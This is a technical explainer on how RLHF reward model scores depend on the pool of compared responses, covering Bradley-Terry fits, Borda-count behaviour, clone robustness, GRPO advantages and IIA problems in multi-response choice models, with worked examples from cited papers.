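# How reward model scores depend on the other responses they are compared with

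## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what a score means

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers use that number as a stand-in for human judgement when they train a language model, since people cannot grade every response produced during training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards responses with high scores. Most reward models learn from comparisons between responses, and many newer systems also compare responses when scoring them, so a response's score can depend partly on the other responses.

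### From prompts to a trained policy

The overall procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

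*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes in detail the standard way to train a reward model from comparisons. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better of two drawn at random. The record of each choice contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The reward model is itself a language model with a linear layer added at the end. It processes the prompt and the complete response, and the linear layer converts its internal representation at the last position into a single number.

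People find it hard to grade responses consistently. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better. Grades from 1 to 10 do add something that a choice lacks, which is the distance between two responses. But if experts give different grades to similar answers, a model fitted to those grades has to fit the inconsistency.

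Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players. They asked people which of two video clips, each one to two seconds long, showed better behaviour. In some domains people found comparing clips easier than scoring them, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

In a more direct test, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both pairwise preferences and ratings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when judges' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when the rankings are identical. W averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aesthetic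 dimension. The experts made far more pairwise judgements than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for preferences in control experiments with equal numbers. The format is the likely cause, since the judges and paintings were the same in both conditions, though five experts is a small panel and the result may not carry over to chatbot answers.

The experiment also showed that preferences alone gave a ranking in arbitrary units, so the score of a landscape could not be compared with the score of a figure painting. Zhao and colleagues had to add back some of the ratings to set a common scale. Reward models for text have the same problem when scores are compared across prompts.

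### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo described it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. For a prompt x and responses A and B:

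P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

To train the reward model, developers minimise the average of the following loss over all the recorded choices:

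loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's down. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore contribute very little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in emphasis on hard examples and says the push is largest for pairs with similar scores, but the formula gives a larger push for pairs that the model orders incorrectly.

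Now suppose the scores are 7.0 and 6.0. The difference is again 1.0, so the predicted preference is again 73%, and the loss and the push on the scores are the same as before.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much better it is. A trivial improvement that nearly everyone notices can therefore produce a larger difference than a deep one that people dispute. Suppose two answers are identical except for one typo, and 95 out of 100 annotators prefer the clean one. The model needs a score difference of about 2.9 to match them. If two quite different essays split the annotators 60 to 40, it needs a difference of only 0.4.

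The logistic formula is also only an approximation to how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This caps the predicted preference at 95%. More fundamentally, real choices may not fit any single scale of scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training then finds the closest available fit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This weighting is one way the pool of compared responses affects the scores.

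### Each prompt has its own zero

The example with 2.0 and 7.0 generalises. Take any trained reward model and add a constant c(x) to every score on prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt if you like. Inside the formula the constants cancel:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding an offset c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot determine c(x), however many developers collect. In Zhao's terms, the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 3 might belong to the best of a dozen answers to a coding question and to the worst of a dozen goldfish poems. A trained network still gives each response a definite score, and its offsets are probably not random because it uses the same weights for every prompt, but the labels can't be used to check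 those offsets.

Developers can safely use the scores to pick the best response to a single prompt, but not to filter a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 3, because that threshold will be strict on some prompts and lax on others. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, partly because comparisons don't determine the rewards' absolute level.

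Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. A cautious way to combine them is to take the lowest score that any model gives. But suppose one model scores two responses at 2.0 and 1.0 while another scores them at 6.0 and 6.5. The minimum always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence, only because its scores have a different zero point. To fix this, they added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. The models then share a zero point, which roughly corresponds to the average of the responses that annotators compared on that prompt. The penalty therefore makes the absolute level of a score depend on the other responses in the comparisons.

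There are other ways to avoid a separate free constant for each prompt. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually accurate, don't have a free constant, as Eisenstein and colleagues note. Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this, and argues that it can improve label quality because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score. The two prompts' constants don't cancel in such a comparison, so enough comparisons linking the prompts would leave only one free constant for the whole dataset. But it is hard to know what annotators mean when they judge a poem about a goldfish to be better than an explanation of tax law.

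### Scoring alone, in pairs and in lists

A pointwise scorer receives one response at a time, a pairwise scorer receives two together, and a listwise scorer receives a longer list. The same terms describe training data. A grade for one response is a pointwise label, a choice between two is pairwise, and an ordering of four is listwise.

The most common kind of reward model learns from pairs of responses but, as Xiao and Zhu stress, scores each response independently when it is used. Once training has ended, its weights are fixed and its input contains a single response. Its scores therefore depend on the responses compared in the training data, but not on the other responses the policy has just written to the same prompt.

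An LLM judge, by contrast, is a language model that receives written instructions to evaluate responses, sometimes with extra training for the job. It often sees both responses together. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench that contains the user's question, both assistants' answers, and instructions to choose A, B or a tie. The judge's assessment of the first answer can then depend on anything in the second.

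### Selecting responses and training on them

Best-of-n selection is the simpler of two common uses of reward model scores. It samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, with no further training of the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so the arbitrary zero point doesn't affect which response is chosen. With a pointwise reward model, the other responses affect whether a response is chosen but not its score.

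The other use is reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each response that determines how strongly to raise or lower its probability. This number is the advantage. In the classical form that Xiao and Zhu present, it is the reward the policy obtained minus the reward it could have expected, and a separate network has to learn to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, known as rollouts, and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

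advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Whether training makes a response more or less likely depends on the other scores in its group. Suppose a response scores 1.0 in a group of four. If the other three score 0.0, the group mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the advantage is +1.73, so training makes the response more likely. If the other three score 2.0, the mean is 1.75, the standard deviation is the same, and the advantage is −1.73, so training makes the same response less likely. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant from the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with small and large gaps between scores on the same scale.

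### Dependence on rivals is not noise

A lot of variation in scores has nothing to do with the other responses being compared. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, with 73.9% agreement where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. Each comparison used the same responses both times, so the changes in preference are ordinary label noise. The Bradley-Terry model would predict about the same overall agreement if one response in every pair had an 80% chance of being preferred and people chose independently each time.

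Different reward models can also rank the same responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues built models that differed in the random seed used in pretraining. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses in the same set of 16 more than half the time.

Averaging repeated scores of the same response separates noise from dependence on the other responses. A score that is merely noisy averages out to about the same value whichever responses accompany it, but if the score depends on those responses, its average shifts when they change. Further repetition then only estimates the new average more precisely. The GRPO advantage above changed from +1.73 to −1.73 with no randomness in the calculation.

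Other responses can affect a response's score in six ways. Two arise while the reward model is being trained, through the pool of responses that annotators compare and through the training batch, which is the set of examples the model processes together before each weight update. Two arise when a scorer is running. The hardware batch, the set of unrelated requests that a chip processes at the same time, can slightly alter the arithmetic, and a judge's context can include other responses in the same prompt. The last two arise when developers turn judgements into a training signal, either by ranking a group of rollouts against one another or by normalising their scores with the mean and spread of a group or batch.

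## How the pool of compared responses shapes the learned reward

Developers draw the responses that annotators compare from a distribution called the candidate pool. Even with a pointwise reward model, changing the pool can change which of two responses gets the higher score, although every annotator's opinion of those two stays the same.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and each annotator has a firm ranking of them.

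| Ranking, best first | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% |
| B, A, C | 5% |
| B, C, A | 35% |
| C, A, B | 10% |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons, because the first and last groups both rank A above B. A beats C in 55% of comparisons, and B beats C in 90%.

If the developers collect only comparisons between A and B, the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, and A scores 0.41 higher than B, the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference. If they add C and compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.86 for A and 1.08 for B, with C's score fixed at 0 because only differences matter. B now scores higher than A, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B.

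The new scores minimize the loss, but their prediction for every pair is off by about 15 percentage points. They predict that A beats B 45% of the time (actually 60%), A beats C 70% (actually 55%), and B beats C 75% (actually 90%).

The fit fails because the Bradley-Terry model requires the odds of A beating C to equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Those odds are 1.5 (60 to 40) and 9 (90 to 10), so the odds of A beating C would have to be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which is a 93% preference for A. The actual figure is 55%. The fit fails even though each annotator has a consistent ranking and the majority preferences are also consistent, with A beating both B and C, and B beating C.

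### Why frequent pairs count for more

Pukdee and colleagues derive their result about pair frequencies by splitting the training loss into two parts. Write ω for the real probability that annotators prefer one response in a pair to the other, and p for the probability that the model predicts. Up to a normalising factor, the expected training loss is then:

expected loss = constant + average over compared pairs of KL(ω, p)

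KL(ω, p) = ω log(ω/p) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

The second line is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p approximates ω. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. The constant comes from disagreement among annotators, which no scores can remove. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, regardless of which response won.

If some set of scores makes the divergence zero for every pair, how often each pair appears doesn't affect the learned scores. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair increases the error on another, and the best fit gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often. In the example, the error on A against B is zero when that is the only pair and 15 points when it is one of three.

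More data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues constructed two sets of synthetic preferences over 16 items. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores, but only one followed the Bradley-Terry model. With training on up to 131,072 comparisons from each set, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores in both cases. But at the largest sample size, the predicted preference probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that violated Bradley-Terry, compared with 2.8 for the set that followed it.

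They also give an exact condition for a perfect fit. Let P(x, y, y′) be how often the data contain y as the winner and y′ as the loser on prompt x. A perfect fit exists if and only if there is some positive function h for which

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. This is the rule that odds must multiply, with h as the exponential of the score.

The Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit if the winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. Developers can do this when they build synthetic comparisons from a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. Developers who make each winner by editing its loser don't have this guarantee, because the winner depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this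 dependence as a warning sign that Bradley-Terry may not fit.

Even a reward model that fits synthetic preference data perfectly gives scores that depend on the pool. The labels in such a dataset record which generator wrote each response, so replacing the bad generator with a different one changes the preferences themselves. It also changes the ratio of the probabilities that the two generators assign to a response, and therefore the response's score.

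### The best fit matches average win rates

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes the best fit when data is unlimited, the reward function can give each response any score, and both responses in each comparison come from the same pool. The fitted scores then correctly predict the win rate of each response in the pool against the pool as a whole.

This follows from the slope of the loss. If training raises the score of y slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the model's predicted win rate for y minus the actual one, averaged over the responses y is compared with. At the minimum, that average difference is zero. In the example, A actually wins 57.5% of its comparisons with the other two responses, and the fitted scores predict 45% and 70%, which also average 57.5%. The predicted win rate for A is too low against B and too high against C by the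 same amount.

Munos and colleagues use this result to prove that whenever Bradley-Terry can't represent the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the sampling distribution. Take a pool for which the best fit misjudges how often y beats y′. The errors on y's other comparisons must cancel this one. Now halve the share of every response except y′, and give the freed share to y′. The old scores make the same error on each pair as before, but the error against y′ carries more weight, so y's errors no longer cancel. The old scores therefore can't be the best fit for the new pool. (As stated, the theorem says that the gap between y and y′ itself changes. The proof establishes slightly less, namely that the gap between y and at least one response in the pool changes.)

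The table below shows how large the effect can be in this example. A and B make up equal shares of the rest of the pool, and the annotators stay the same throughout.

| C's share of the pool | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.41 |
| 10% | +0.23 |
| 22% | 0.00 |
| 33% | −0.22 |
| 60% | −0.80 |

When the pool contains equal shares of A, B and C, C has the lowest average win rate, but its share of the pool still determines whether A or B comes first. Each time developers gather new comparisons from an updated policy, they change these shares, so the same response can get a new score even though no one has re-evaluated it.

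Munos and colleagues propose instead learning a preference model that takes two responses as input and predicts which one annotators prefer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the model gives each pair the correct probability, whichever pool it came from. They acknowledge that with limited data the pool still matters, because the model will be more accurate on the kinds of pairs that appear more often in its training data.

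### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They assume that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, so their version of the theorem applies to a uniform pool.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any pool, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's probability of beating a rival drawn at random from the pool. The proof uses the matching of predicted and actual win rates, an identity the paper traces back to Zermelo. A response's predicted win rate is the average of σ(its score − the rival's score) over the pool, which rises with the response's own score. A response with a higher learned score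 therefore has a higher predicted win rate, and so a higher Borda score.

From the definition it is easy to see when the pool can reverse the order of two responses:

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = average over rivals z in the pool of [P(A beats z) − P(B beats z)]

The pool can reverse the order of A and B only if A does better against some rivals and B does better against others. In the example, suppose a response compared with itself counts as a tie. A then does 10 points better than B when the rival is A or B, and 35 points worse when the rival is C. A therefore leads as long as C makes up less than 10/45 of the pool, or about 22%, regardless of how the rest is split between A and B.

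Real training usually includes a penalty on large scores, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, extend the result to that case. For every response y in the pool:

real average win rate of y = predicted average win rate of y + k × r(y)

Here k is a constant set by the strength of the penalty. The order is still the Borda order, but the penalty pulls the predicted win rates towards one half. Summing the equation over all the responses shows that the scores must sum to zero, so the penalty sets the pool's average score to zero.

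Some developers avoid Borda without necessarily intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems replace a split vote on a pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first again. These systems instead follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. If the majorities form no cycle, the Copeland order is the same for every pool. However, a 51% majority and a 99% majority produce identical labels, and developers need several annotators for each pair to establish a majority.

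Whether the Borda order is bad depends on what the scores are for. B's lead in the example is defensible, because 90% of annotators rank B first or second while 35% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones. A developer might reasonably want broad acceptability. It is harder to defend letting the result depend on how many responses like C a language model happened to generate.

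### Disagreement is the main source of misfit

Siththaranjan and colleagues trace poor fits to hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. A reward model is usually trained on the pooled choices of many people without information about who made each one, so it has to give one score to a response that different groups value differently.

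They illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The users' comparisons don't record how much each answer matters to them, so training on these comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

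Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one. A refusal to answer a dangerous question might lose nearly every comparison for helpfulness and win nearly every comparison for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the annotators' instructions as input, so the refusal's score depends partly on the proportion of each kind of comparison in the data.

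Siththaranjan and colleagues also count annotators' ordinary inconsistency as hidden context, but it is less likely to change the order of responses. Suppose annotators agree about quality but make random errors with a bell-shaped distribution. Bradley-Terry then fits imperfectly because it assumes a slightly different error distribution. The better response still does better against every rival, so by the formula above, the pool can change the gaps between scores but not their order. The reversal in the example above depended on groups of people wanting different things.

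### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce unbalanced pools. Halpern and colleagues point out that the models' output tends to concentrate around a few kinds of answer, each of which can appear in many versions with different wording, order or length. How many versions of an answer are in the pool then depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

In voting theory, a voting rule is independent of clones if adding duplicates of a candidate can't change the winner. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this to reward learning. They represent each response as a point in space, such as its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. An approximate clone is a new response very close to an existing one. They assume that every annotator values nearby responses nearly equally.

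Their formal requirement concerns a pool M that contains a response x, and a second pool made by adding a clone x′. A learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding any x′ within ε of x has two consequences:

- x and x′ receive scores within δ of each other in the new pool.
- The score of every response already in M changes by at most δ.

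Both datasets have to be representative, meaning that their recorded win rates equal the true ones. Otherwise, adding a clone could legitimately change the scores by providing more information about what annotators think.

Standard training fails the test even for exact copies. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with three groups of annotators whose members each follow Bradley-Terry perfectly. The groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population and rank the responses a, b, c; c, a, b; and b, c, a respectively. Overall, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. With one copy of each response, a has the highest average win rate, at 53%, followed by b at 50%. Adding a second copy of c lowers a to 51% and raises b to about 53%, because it adds another comparison that b usually wins and a usually loses.

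Duplicates can also hurt the response they copy. In the first example, B leads when A, B and C have equal shares of the pool. Adding two close paraphrases of B reduces C's share from 33% to 20%, below the 22% threshold, so A overtakes B. B has its large advantage in comparisons with C, and the paraphrases make those comparisons a smaller share of the total. Two paraphrases of A would have the same effect.

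Developers can merge exact copies of a response before training. Near-copies are harder to handle because any cut-off for merging them is abrupt, so a response just outside it still counts in full.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the effect on text. They had GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, then used the same model to play three types of annotator in the proportions 40%, 30% and 30%. They prompted each type to really like one topic, be mildly interested in another and find the third very uninteresting. The preferences form the same kind of cycle as in the proof.

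Each of the two datasets contained 1,000 comparisons. In the first, the topic of each response was drawn at random from the three. The second added restaurants, a topic close to food, which raised the share of responses about eating from a third to about half. Both datasets used the same annotators. Small neural networks were trained on embeddings of the texts, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

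The reward model trained on the first dataset scored romance highest on average, while the one trained on the second scored art highest. The paper plots the changes without giving their size, but the design allows a rough estimate. If the simulated annotators followed their instructions exactly, romance's average win rate would fall from 53% to 50% and art's would rise from 50% to 55%, while food's would barely move. The topics' win rates are close enough that these small changes can alter which topic scores highest.

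The experiment provides limited evidence about real reward models. It covers one prompt, with artificial annotators whose tastes the researchers chose to produce the problem, and "restaurants" is a related topic rather than a near-identical text. Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't establish how common clones are in practice, and that answers to a plain request to describe Paris would probably mix the topics. The experiment does show that the effect still occurs in a neural network trained on text when each response appears in only one comparison, a case the theory doesn't cover.

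### Giving crowded responses less weight

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. A response's weight is the share of points, drawn at random from the whole space of possible responses, that are closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Each comparison's term in the loss is then multiplied by the weights of both its responses.

They illustrate the weights on a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response, at (0.9, 1), lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The duplicate and the original divide the area around their corner, and their combined weight is 0.42, only a little more than the original's 0.375.

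Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted method is robust to approximate clones. The method ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, in which a group of similar competing responses counts as roughly one. When the pool covers the space evenly, all the weights are equal and the method is the same as ordinary training. In the Paris experiment, the average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same when restaurants were added to the list.

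The method has several drawbacks. The developer must choose an embedding and a measure of distance, and must also define the space of possible responses. For the Paris experiment, the researchers used a cube in the embedding space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. They concede that such a cube may include many points that don't correspond to any reasonable answer. When they repeated the test with a narrower region, romance still ranked first.

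The proof also assumes that every pair has been compared often enough to know its true win rate. In practice, a language model often writes new responses for each comparison, so most pairs are never compared and the rest are compared only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as a single option, although the clusters could be near-duplicates of one another.

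Most importantly, the weighted scores are still relative to a set of other responses. Procaccia and colleagues show that their loss approximates the one a developer would get by comparing responses spread evenly across the entire embedding space. The reference set is then a region of that space instead of the responses the language model wrote. This is an improvement if the region is well chosen, since the developer can at least state what it is. But an embedding might give a trivial difference in tone a large area and an important difference in accuracy a small one. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe the guarantee as holding only relative to a fixed geometry.

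Reweighting also does not recover how much annotators value a response on average. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that both prefer one response to another exactly a third of the time, but whose average rewards can differ by any amount, so no method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

### When preferences do fit Bradley-Terry

If a single set of scores explains every preference exactly, those scores correctly predict the average win rates in every possible pool. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training then recovers the same score differences whichever responses the developers compare. A response still wins more often against weaker rivals, but the scores account for the rivals' strength.

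The absolute scores can still change. Suppose two responses differ by 2.0 and a very light penalty makes the scores sum to zero, so they score +1.0 and −1.0. Adding a copy of the worse response changes the scores to about +1.33, −0.67 and −0.67. The gap is still 2.0, but standard training technically fails the formal clone test here too, because the test applies to absolute scores.

When data are limited, the learned reward again depends on the pool, but for a different reason. If a pool consists of two groups of responses and no comparison links them, the data don't determine how the groups compare. Weak links leave their relative position uncertain. Pukdee and colleagues use "connectivity" to mean how well a dataset determines the score differences that matter at test time. In one synthetic experiment, they kept the true scores fixed and varied the pool of losing responses. When the losers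 were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good, connectivity fell and the learned ranking was less accurate, although high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks, using test labels from another reward model. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own comparisons ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly. Training on SHP gave 78.4%. The two safety-focused datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, had much lower connectivity to the test set and gave 74.8% and 74.0%. The pool of responses accounts for only part of the gap, because the datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what criteria.

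A real reward model also can't set each response's score independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Preferences may follow Bradley-Terry perfectly and still require scores the network can't represent, in which case training again finds a compromise weighted by the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case for reward models whose scores are a linear function of fixed features. In some populations, every annotator prefers one response to another, but the best-fitting model ranks the two in the opposite order because comparisons between other responses dominate the fit.

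## What changes when annotators choose among more than two responses

An interface can show annotators more than two responses and ask them to pick the best one or rank them all. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, put the usual maximum at four responses, and in their own survey they asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick one response out of four. People also choose among several responses in ordinary use, for example when a language model suggests several replies to a support worker, who sends one of them. To learn from such choices, developers need a formula for how people choose from a list, and the standard formula can score one response above another that more people like.

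### The softmax choice model

The usual extension of Bradley-Terry gives each response in a set S a probability that depends on the exponential of its score:

P(annotator chooses y from S) = exp(r(y)) / sum over all z in S of exp(r(z))

This is the softmax, or logit, choice model. If three responses score 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that 58% of annotators choose the first and 21% choose each of the others. With two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. Training again minimises the average of −log P over the recorded choices.

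The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore the probability of choosing A from all three, times the probability of choosing B over C.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a population whose choices would follow the softmax formula exactly. Each person's liking for a response is a score shared by everyone plus a personal random term, and the person picks the response with the highest total. The random terms are independent across responses and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. This independence is implausible because it means that someone who is unusually fond of one response is no more likely than anyone else to be unusually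 fond of its paraphrase.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing the softmax probability of response A by that of response B gives exp(r(A) − r(B)), which doesn't depend on the other responses in the set. Adding a third response therefore leaves this ratio unchanged. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the psychologist Duncan Luce made it the basis of his theory of choice in 1959.

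Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. When offered "dog" and "cat", they split evenly, so the two answers get equal scores. If "feline" is added with the same score as "cat", the softmax model predicts that a third of people choose each word. The predicted share for "dog" falls from a half to a third, even though nobody's taste in pets has changed. A more realistic prediction is that half still choose "dog", while a quarter choose "cat" and a quarter choose "feline".

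Voting theorists use "IIA" for a different property. A method of combining preferences satisfies their version if adding a candidate can't change which of two others the method ranks higher. Standard reward learning assumes Luce's IIA but violates the voting version. This violation is the pool effect from the previous section, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also reproduces it in a simulated policy. Luce's IIA causes a separate problem when annotators choose from larger sets.

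### How the less popular response wins

Xu and colleagues consider a population in which 60% of people are type 1 and the rest are type 2. Each person likes only responses of their own type, and everyone is indifferent between two responses of the same type. Each annotator sees the same three responses, y₁ and y₂ of type 1 and y₃ of type 2.

The type-1 people divide their choices between y₁ and y₂, so each gets 30%, and y₃ gets 40%. To match these shares, the scores must satisfy

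exp(r(y₃) − r(y₁)) = 0.4 / 0.3, so r(y₃) − r(y₁) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29

The type that 40% of people like gets the higher score. If annotators had seen only y₂ and y₃, they would have split 60 to 40, and type 1 would have scored higher by ln(3/2), about 0.41.

The reversal in the previous section occurred because the model could not fit the data. Here the softmax model fits the recorded choices perfectly, so the training loss does not reveal the error. The error appears only when someone uses the scores on a different set of responses. The scores predict that y₃ would beat y₁ in 57% of direct comparisons, but the actual rate is 40%.

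In practice, the base model (the language model before this training) generates the sets, and their composition varies. Let q be the share of its responses that are of type 1, p the share of people who like type 1, and n the number of responses in each set. Xu and colleagues prove that for n of three or more and unlimited data, the trained policy produces only type-2 responses if

p < F(q), where F(q) = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ)

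F(q) is the average share of places that type 1 fills in sets containing both types. If the two types had equal scores, the softmax model would predict that people choose type 1 in a fraction F(q) of these sets. When people choose it less often, training lowers its score. Sets with only one type don't affect the types' relative scores.

For a base model that produces type 1 80% of the time, the thresholds are as follows.

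| Responses in each set | Share of people who must like type 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.78 |

A pair that contains both types always has one of each, so the threshold for pairs is 0.50 whatever the base model produces. With larger sets, the threshold rises as the base model improves. If the base model produced type 1 responses 90% of the time, the threshold for four responses would be 0.71. So if a model already gives most people what they want, it takes a larger majority to preserve that behaviour.

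Simulations with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8 gave the same pattern. Given enough data, training on pairs led to a policy that consistently produced type 1, and training on larger sets led to one that consistently produced type 2. Sets of three are exactly at the threshold, so both types would get the same score with unlimited data. With sets of four, type 2 scores about 0.30 higher, despite being less popular. The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

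The complete switch to type 2 is partly due to how Xu and colleagues set up policy training. Their objective multiplies the reward by the number of recorded choices, so the penalty for drifting from the base model becomes negligible as data accumulates. With a fixed penalty of ordinary strength, type 2's reward lead of 0.30 would shift the policy less. For example, if the reward and the penalty had equal weight, the share of type-1 responses would fall from 80% to about 75%.

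### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested the effect on text using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled 100 responses each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing. GPT-3.5 usually answered in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background about Robert Oppenheimer.

The experiment used two training datasets of 800 queries each. In the first, every query had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the second, every query had one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. In 30% of cases, it was told to choose the best concise answer, which usually led it to pick GPT-3.5's response. In the other 70%, its instructions described someone trying to learn more, which usually led it to pick a response from GPT-4. The simulated annotators chose a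 GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether they had two responses to choose from or four.

That constant 70% violates IIA. If GPT-4's response wins 70% of pairs, the softmax model predicts that annotators choosing among three such responses and one from GPT-3.5 will pick a GPT-4 response about 88% of the time.

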